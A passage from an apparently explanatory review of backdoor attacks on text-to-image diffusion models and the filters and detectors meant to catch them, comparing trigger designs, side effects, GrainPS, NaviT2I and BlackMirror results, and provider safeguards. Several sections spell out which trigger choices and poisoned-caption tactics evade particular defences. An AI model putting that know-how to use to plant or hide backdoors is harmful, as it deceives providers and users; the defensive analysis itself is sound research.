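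Whatever the replacement, the damage was mostly limited to concepts close to the erased one. Among replacements that removed the subject, those closely related to it did the least damage. For example, redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another dog breed, preserved the other objects better than redirecting it to an unrelated subject or an empty prompt. Synonyms did even less damage but did not erase the subject.

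A trigger close to its target may therefore be easier to hide, because it changes the picture less and has less effect on pictures from similar prompts. Braun and colleagues found, however, that such a trigger worked no better. The comparison with erasing words is only an analogy, because an erased word always produces its replacement, while a backdoor may add a small object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

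### Which designs should show most

A backdoor's side effects are easier to notice when the trigger is close in meaning to words that users often type. A backdoor attached to "leash" might also respond to "collar" or "harness", and one attached to "glacier" might respond to "iceberg". If users mostly ask for dogs, "leash" should therefore cause more visible side effects than "glacier". On a public service with prompts on every subject, the unrelated word largely loses this advantage, and a rare word with few close neighbours is harder to notice than a common one, whether or not it is related to the prompt.

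Combined words should cause the fewest side effects if the training includes clean examples with only one of the words. Those examples serve the same purpose as the dog photo in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Without them, either word alone, or a word close to it, might activate the backdoor. Even with them, a pair such as "senator" and "drafting" might activate a backdoor meant for "president" and "writing", because the clean examples don't cover similar pairs.

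For prompts close to the target, the trigger's design should matter much less. Chen and Zhu saw severe damage even with an unrelated trigger. Planting a style in the text encoder is the riskiest choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and a combined-word trigger would not necessarily reduce that risk.

### Testing both neighbourhoods

Testing a random sample of words can reveal a backdoor because words close to the trigger may also be affected. Suppose a tester picks 100 concepts at random from the 2,000 in the *Nightshade* experiment. The chance of including the poisoned concept is 5%, but the chance of including at least one concept within a distance of 6 from it is about 62%. Those neighbours failed in at least 69% of pictures, so a few pictures of each would be enough to raise suspicion. A more selective backdoor would affect fewer neighbours, so a random sample would be less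 likely to reveal it.

A tester who has a trusted copy of the model can give it and the suspect model the same prompts and random noise, then look for groups of related words whose pictures have changed in the same way. *TokenScanner* (2026) automates part of this for LoRAs, small add-on files that customise an image generator. It measures how strongly the add-on responds to each token in the vocabulary, in both the text encoder and the denoiser. A cluster of strong responses would be more informative than a strong response to one isolated word, which could be a quirk.

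The target needs a separate test, with prompts that explicitly ask for many styles and objects. Combining 50 styles with 20 objects gives 1,000 prompts. If only the black-and-white pictures come out wrong, the tester has learned something about the target without knowing the trigger. The search for the trigger is then easier because the tester knows which feature to look for. The Semantic Drift Score is a quick first check because it requires no pictures, but it is exactly zero for a backdoor that leaves the text encoder unchanged.

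Side effects may also remain after a defence neutralises the trigger word. Chen and Zhu argue that such defences change little except the representation of that word, and so leave the distortion around the target in place. They infer this from how the defences work rather than from measurements.

A defender could mistake a safety edit for a backdoor, because erasing a concept from a model can also affect prompts close to that concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared models before and after concept erasure on 5,056 prompts. Accuracy on concepts that should have been kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the drop was largest for the concepts closest to the erased one. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

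A model may also draw some things worse after any edit. Bui and colleagues found that "oboe" and "bell cote", which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time, got worse whatever they erased. A fair test would therefore compare the suspect model with several harmlessly fine-tuned ones on the same prompts close to the trigger. Chen and Zhu did test a harmlessly fine-tuned encoder, and its CLIP scores barely changed, but they used general prompts rather than the black-and-white ones where the backdoored encoder failed.

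## How well filters and detectors work against ordinary-word triggers

Looking for side effects takes many pictures and usually a trusted copy of the model. Filters and detectors need fewer resources because they check one training pair or one prompt at a time, but researchers built the early ones to catch triggers that looked strange.

### What older triggers gave away

A typical rare-token trigger is "cf", which hardly ever appears in normal English. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes that software and people can easily spot it, while a common phrase such as "teddy bear" attracts less attention.

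Software can detect look-alike characters that people miss, because the characters have different numeric codes. Struppek and colleagues used Cyrillic and Greek letters that look like a Latin "o". The defence in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a dictionary that converts such characters to the matching English letters. The defence cut the success rate of two non-Latin triggers from 100% to zero. A service that accepts Russian prompts can't convert every Cyrillic letter, but it could convert one in the middle of an English word.

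Blocking "cf" also does not inconvenience users, so a list of forbidden triggers is practical if the defender can find them. *WeDef* (2022), on defences for text classifiers, describes a scan that inserts one word at a time into 100 harmless texts and treats the word as a trigger if it changes more than 90% of the labels. That threshold would miss many triggers in image generators. For example, "pillow" made Braun and colleagues' model draw smoking only 66.2% of the time. The scan would also miss any backdoor that needs two words at once. Even if a scan found an ordinary trigger word such as "leash", blocking it would be impractical.

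### Perplexity

A perplexity filter needs no list. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a prompt has four words, each with a probability of one in ten. Its perplexity is 10. Adding "cf", with a probability of one in a million, raises it to 100. An ordinary but out-of-place word with a probability of one in a thousand raises it only to 25, and a word that suits the prompt, with a probability of one in 20, to about 11.5. (This assumes that the added word doesn't change the other probabilities.)

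ONION, the filter that Liu and colleagues tried on their colour-word triggers, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that this method assumes a randomly inserted, meaningless word greatly raises perplexity. A related-word trigger doesn't. An unrelated one raises it somewhat, but people who write image prompts often combine unlikely things on purpose, so a threshold low enough to catch "glacier" would also flag many harmless prompts. Deleting the flagged word is also riskier in an image generator than in a classifier, because the word may name what the user wanted to see.

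*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* tested ONION on a toxic-comment classifier whose backdoor required several trigger words at once. ONION reduced the attack success rate from 99.18% to 67.76%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean comments from 82.44% to 68.91%. The paper attributes this result to the trigger words not being rare. The test may slightly understate ONION's performance, because some comments were not in English and had no usable perplexity score. Still, ONION also missed most of Liu and colleagues' triggers.

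### Captions that leave something out

Filters for training data compare the caption with the picture, so they don't depend on the trigger looking odd. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) calculated a CLIP score for each captioned picture they had collected from the web and dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples.

How strict a threshold is depends on the version of CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?*, the threshold that keeps the best-matching 30% of DataComp, another large collection, is 0.281 for one version and 0.243 for a larger one.

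A CLIP-score filter is good at removing pictures that crudely mismatch their captions, such as Dai and colleagues' chessboards before alterations gave them abnormally high scores. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes mismatched pairs as often easy to detect, unlike pairs whose caption and picture agree.

A caption that is true but incomplete usually passes. Suppose a photograph of a president scores 0.33 with its caption, and someone adds a red tie that the caption doesn't mention. In a simplified model, the tie adds a component to the picture's embedding at right angles to both the caption and the rest of the picture. If this component is ε times as long as the original embedding, the score becomes

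0.33 / √(1 + ε²)

For a small detail with ε = 0.3, the score is 0.316, which still passes. If the unmentioned content counts as much as everything else in the picture, ε is 1 and the score falls to 0.233, which fails. Naseh and colleagues' poisoned pairs probably passed such a filter because the details their captions left out were small. A filter could not require complete captions, because hardly any caption mentions everything in the picture.

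The CLIP score has the same weakness when a defender uses it to check a finished model's pictures against the prompts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *BlackMirror* that the score clearly separated triggered from harmless prompts only when the backdoor replaced the whole picture. With a backdoor that made pictures black and white, the score flagged 32% of triggered prompts and 36% of harmless ones, which is no better than guessing.

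### Rewriting the prompt

A service can also rewrite every prompt without deciding which ones are suspicious. Besides converting look-alike letters, Chew and colleagues replaced some words with synonyms, translated others ("white cat" could become "white gato") and introduced small spelling errors ("beautiful car" could become "beautful car").

This defense worked about as well on ordinary words as on invented ones. For VillanDiffusion, an attack that produces a fixed picture, it cut the success rate from 99% to 28% with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% with the made-up word "mignneko". For a different attack, which had linked "beautiful car" to a breed of dog, the rate fell from 100% to zero.

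Synonym replacement alone was much less effective in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. It lowered the attack success rate for the trigger "beautiful dog" by only 16.1 percentage points, from 61.1%, and did not lower the rate for a look-alike letter at all. Chew and colleagues' better results may be largely due to the spelling errors and translations, although the attacks also differed.

The two papers also report different effects on image quality. In the "latte coffee" test, Chew and colleagues report that the Fréchet Inception Distance improved slightly, from 28.92 to 22.73. Lin and colleagues report that it rose by about 110 points with the same trigger phrase, which would make the defence unusable. It therefore makes sense to measure the effect of prompt rewriting on one's own users' prompts before adopting it.

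*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* replaced 30% of the words in each comment (not counting very common words such as "the") with synonyms from WordNet. The attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 26.95%, while accuracy on clean comments fell by only about two points. Choosing synonyms with the right part of speech lowered attack success further, to 22.68%, but took more than 80 times as long.

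The results depend on how often the rewriting changes a trigger word and how often the replacement still works. If each of *n* trigger words has a chance *q* of being replaced, and a replacement works with probability *s*, the whole trigger survives with probability

(1 − *q* + *qs*)ⁿ

If *q* = 0.3 and synonyms never activate the backdoor, a single-word trigger survives 70% of the time, a three-word trigger 34% and a four-word trigger 24%. If synonyms work 90% of the time, a four-word trigger survives 89% of the time. The WordNet result is close to the 34% and 24% figures, so synonyms probably seldom activated the backdoor in that test.

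Whether replacing a trigger with a synonym disables the backdoor depends largely on how the attacker planted it. Chew and colleagues plotted the embeddings for "beautiful car" before and after the attack. The trigger had moved next to its target, the dog breed, while phrases it used to be close to, such as "beautiful automobile", had stayed where they were. Replacing the trigger with one of these phrases therefore restores an ordinary picture. The backdoor in the WordNet test was also selective, because its training included incomplete triggers with normal labels.

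Raghuram and colleagues' "honest opinion" backdoor had no such training, and "truthful" worked almost as well as "honest". Dai and colleagues' attack also lost only eight points when the text was rewritten. SemBD's trigger is a meaning, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the trigger.

A more aggressive rewrite would break more triggers but would also change what users asked for. In one of the WordNet examples, "where you want to be" became "where you neediness to be". A classifier can often tolerate such errors, but they change the image a generator produces. WordNet's senses of "dog" include a frankfurter, so replacing the word with a random synonym could produce a picture of a sausage instead of a dog.

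### GrainPS: what a word does to the object

Detectors can also look inside the model. *T2IShield* and *UFID* work best on backdoors whose trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, which Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call universal backdoors in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*. In a class-specific backdoor, the trigger changes only one kind of object. For example, EvilEdit edits the denoiser's cross-attention matrices so that "beautiful cat" produces a zebra and leaves the rest of the scene as requested. On EvilEdit, *T2IShield* reached an F1 score of only 36% and *UFID* reached 6%.

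Xu and colleagues' own detector, GrainPS, measures how each word affects the prompt's objects. It finds the object words with a grammar tagger and pairs each with every word in the prompt. It then compares, for example, the cross-attention keys and values for "beautiful cat" with those for "cat" alone. In a clean model the two sets are very similar, because "beautiful" doesn't change what the object is.

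Some harmless words also change an object a lot. A motorcycle store looks quite different from other stores, so GrainPS subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, gives to the same two phrases:

score = similarity in the image generator − similarity in BERT

In an invented example, "motorcycle store" and "store" might have a similarity of 0.5 in the generator and 0.7 in BERT, for a score of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. If "beautiful cat" and "cat" had similarities of 0.4 and 0.9, their score would be −0.5. Xu and colleagues used harmless captions to set the threshold at −0.29, so only the second pair would count as suspicious. GrainPS flags a word once it appears in enough suspicious pairs, counting pairs of adjacent words double.

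GrainPS achieved an average F1 score of 91.29% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in tests of four attacks with six backdoored models each. EvilEdit was the hardest attack to detect. GrainPS caught 90.61% of its triggered prompts, with a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 83.99%. GrainPS also identifies the trigger word, which *T2IShield* never did for EvilEdit.

GrainPS needs access to the model's weights and assumes that the trigger distorts an object word. A backdoor that adds a logo or changes the style of the whole picture might not distort one, and Xu and colleagues tested neither kind. GrainPS looks promising for combined-word triggers when one of the words names an object, because it would automatically check "writing" together with "president", for example. It would never check two trigger words together if neither named an object.

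### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, measure the whole denoiser's response instead. Zhai was also first author of the 2023 experiments on patches, styles and swapped objects. The detector, NaviT2I, skips very common words, replaces each remaining token in the prompt with a blank, one at a time, and records how much the denoiser's internal activity changes. It divides this change by the change in the prompt's embedding, because removing an important word should have a large effect even in a clean model.

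The final score compares the largest value with the average of the lower ones, leaving out roughly the top quarter:

score = largest value / average of the lower values

Suppose the six words of a prompt have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The lower four average 1.0, so the score is 4. Without the last word, the score would be about 1.2.

NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step for each comparison, because the prompt influences the image most in the early steps. When the researchers switched prompts partway through, the finished image followed the earlier prompt, even if the later one had guided more of the steps. Checking a typical caption took about seven steps in total, compared with 50 to generate an image. On the same hardware, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, T2IShield about 7.5 and UFID 33.

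The main results use AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. NaviT2I averaged 96.3%, but scored lower on some ordinary-word triggers.

| What the backdoor does | Trigger | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the whole picture | mignneko | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Replaces the whole picture | kitty | 98.9 | 94.5 |
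| Adds a patch | an invisible character | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Adds a patch | I like this photo. | 89.7 | 79.2 |
| Replaces one object | beautiful cat | 85.5 | 71.7 |

The first four rows give two fairly direct comparisons of the same attack with a strange trigger and an ordinary one. The ordinary trigger was harder to detect both times, by one point and by seven. The kind of backdoor seems to matter at least as much, because "kitty" was much easier to detect than "beautiful cat", although both are everyday wording.

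Masking works well against combined-word triggers when every word is necessary, because removing any one word turns the backdoor off. It should work less well when part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. The backdoor with the sentence trigger also activated on 7% of harmless prompts, so it may not have needed every word of the sentence, which could help explain the lower score.

Like GrainPS, NaviT2I needs access to the model's internals and a set of harmless prompts for choosing the threshold. It flags any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of those prompts would be flagged.

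### BlackMirror: comparing the prompt with the picture

Customers of an online image generator usually can't inspect its weights, so BlackMirror uses only prompts and pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times. BlackMirror keeps the picture objects that appear in most of the five lists, then treats any object found in only the prompt or only the picture as suspicious. It uses similar checks to look for added patches and styles.

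Most such differences are harmless. A generator may add a tree to a park when the prompt doesn't mention one, and the vision-language model also makes mistakes. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates more pictures and checks whether the difference persists. A trigger should keep producing its target, while a chance addition should disappear. For an added object, the score is the vision-language model's average confidence that the object is in the new pictures.

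Without its second stage, BlackMirror raised false alarms on 93.06% of harmless prompts, compared with 15.09% when it generated five additional pictures.

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on triggers including "beautiful cat", "cute dog", "kitty" and "latte". For "beautiful cat", it detected 85.71% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on 10.34% of harmless ones. The false alarm rate matches 3 errors in 29 prompts. If the sample was that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Li and colleagues write that the false alarm rate for swapped objects is below 5%, but their table shows rates of up to 14.29%.

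Two of BlackMirror's assumptions could fail for the word pairs that Naseh and colleagues used. It assumes that correctly drawn objects are unrelated to the trigger, and that a detail is a coincidence if it disappears when the words for those objects are removed. In "a president writing a speech", the president is correctly drawn but is also half of the trigger. Removing the word would turn off the backdoor, so the red tie that the backdoor adds would look like a coincidence.

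BlackMirror also requires the target to appear almost every time, with a threshold of 0.999 for objects. The bald president with a red tie appeared in 64.6% of pictures. At that rate, the target would appear in the original picture and all five additional ones only about 7% of the time. The same problem would affect any backdoor whose target appears only some of the time, whatever its trigger.

### The detectors by type of attack

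Li and colleagues' comparison includes all three detectors. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| What the backdoor changes | Trigger | GrainPS | NaviT2I | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | everyday word | 93.09 | 87.13 | 80.00 |
| One object | beautiful cat | 86.93 | 68.89 | 85.71 |
| One object | placeholder token | 88.40 | 92.00 | 97.78 |
| One object | look-alike letter | 96.73 | 92.16 | 98.04 |
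| One object | invisible character | – | 86.96 | 86.96 |
| Added patch | invisible character | – | 92.93 | 90.57 |
| Added style | look-alike letter | – | 88.66 | 90.91 |
| Added style | invisible character | – | 88.42 | 85.71 |
| Average false alarm rate | | 8.10 | 9.27 | 15.09 |

The GrainPS scores are identical to those in Xu and colleagues' paper, so they come from different prompts and a slightly older version of Stable Diffusion. The triggers may also differ slightly. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little. On the four attacks that all three were tested on, GrainPS averaged 91.3%, BlackMirror 90.4% and NaviT2I 85.0%.

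For someone with access to the weights, GrainPS looks like the best choice against backdoors that use an ordinary-word trigger to swap one object for another. NaviT2I is faster and also detects backdoors that add patches or change styles. BlackMirror does nearly as well without access to the weights, but it must generate several extra images and raises more false alarms.

The three detectors caught between 62% and 91% of prompts triggered by "beautiful cat" and raised false alarms on 10% to 18% of harmless ones. This is the only everyday phrase for which all three have comparable results on a local change. The phrase also puts an adjective next to the object it alters, which suits GrainPS particularly well. None of the tests included "hand" with a banana, "pillow" as a trigger for smoking or "president" with "writing". They also didn't compare related with unrelated words, so they can't show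 which are easier to detect.

The results also come from existing attacks, not from attackers trying to avoid these detectors. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack first presented as *Trigger without Trace*. It reports that, on average, over 98% of the attack's triggered samples passed three detectors (*UFID* and two versions of *T2IShield*).

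### When almost every prompt is harmless

In these tests, about half of the prompts contained a trigger. On a real service, almost none would, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, which is better than any of the results for "beautiful cat". If one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, the share of alarms that are correct is

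(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2%. In a million prompts, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 triggered ones and also flag 49,995 harmless ones. With half of the prompts triggered, as in the tests, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

For half of the alarms on the real service to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Raising NaviT2I's threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations would achieve that rate if the scores follow a bell curve, but the detector would then miss more triggers. Combining two detectors with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 3.5%, even if their errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since an unusual prompt could cause errors in both.

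A provider therefore can't refuse every flagged prompt without annoying a lot of people. It could instead send those prompts to a different model. Users would still get a picture, and a false alarm would only waste some computing time.

Alarms are much more informative when the provider groups them by word. GrainPS identifies the suspicious word, and NaviT2I's largest value indicates one. Suppose "glacier" is the trigger and appears in 100 of a million prompts. The detector would flag it about 95 times. An equally common harmless word would get about five flags at most if false alarms were spread evenly, and fewer if they were divided among the other words in each prompt. Ranking words by how often they cause an alarm should then put "glacier" near the top.

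But false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across words, so harmless words such as "motorcycle" that strongly change the meaning of the next word could also rank high. Running the same prompts through a clean model would help remove these words from the list, because they should cause false alarms there too. With a combined-word trigger, the provider would also need to count pairs, and a pair that occurs once in a million prompts would produce too few alarms to stand out.

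### What a provider can do

Checking where a model came from is the easiest protection. Struppek and colleagues describe an attacker who distributes a tampered text encoder through a web address that resembles the real one. Comparing the downloaded file's checksum with one the original developer has published would expose the swap. This check would not help if the developer planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

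Training data needs similar records. LAION-400M lists web addresses instead of the pictures themselves, along with the CLIP score each picture had when Schuhmann and colleagues collected it. If the picture at an address later changes, the stored score still describes the old one. A provider should therefore recalculate the score after downloading and keep a copy of each picture with its source and date. If hundreds of pictures showing the same red tie, which their captions didn't mention, came from a few recently changed websites, the provider could then see the connection. Developers of unified models can also train on each pair in both directions, which weakened the link between picture and text in ToBAC.

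Comparison with a clean model is most useful when a provider has fine-tuned a public model or bought a customised version, because the original can serve as the trusted copy. Some differences are expected. A version trained to draw furniture should draw sofas differently, but that training shouldn't cause it to draw presidents in red ties. The differences most worth inspecting are those on subjects the new training didn't cover, including side effects on prompts close to the trigger.

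The test prompts should cover a range of meanings rather than every word in a dictionary. A provider could group logged prompts by their embeddings and generate 20 images for one prompt from each of 5,000 groups, which would take one machine about 28 hours at one second per image. A vision-language model could list features that keep appearing without being requested. For each suspicious group, the provider could then change one word or one element of the scene at a time to find what activates the backdoor.

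Such a test could miss a backdoor trained to ignore phrases that only resemble its trigger. To find such a backdoor, the provider could keep running the comparison on a random sample of new prompts, since a larger sample is more likely to contain the exact trigger.
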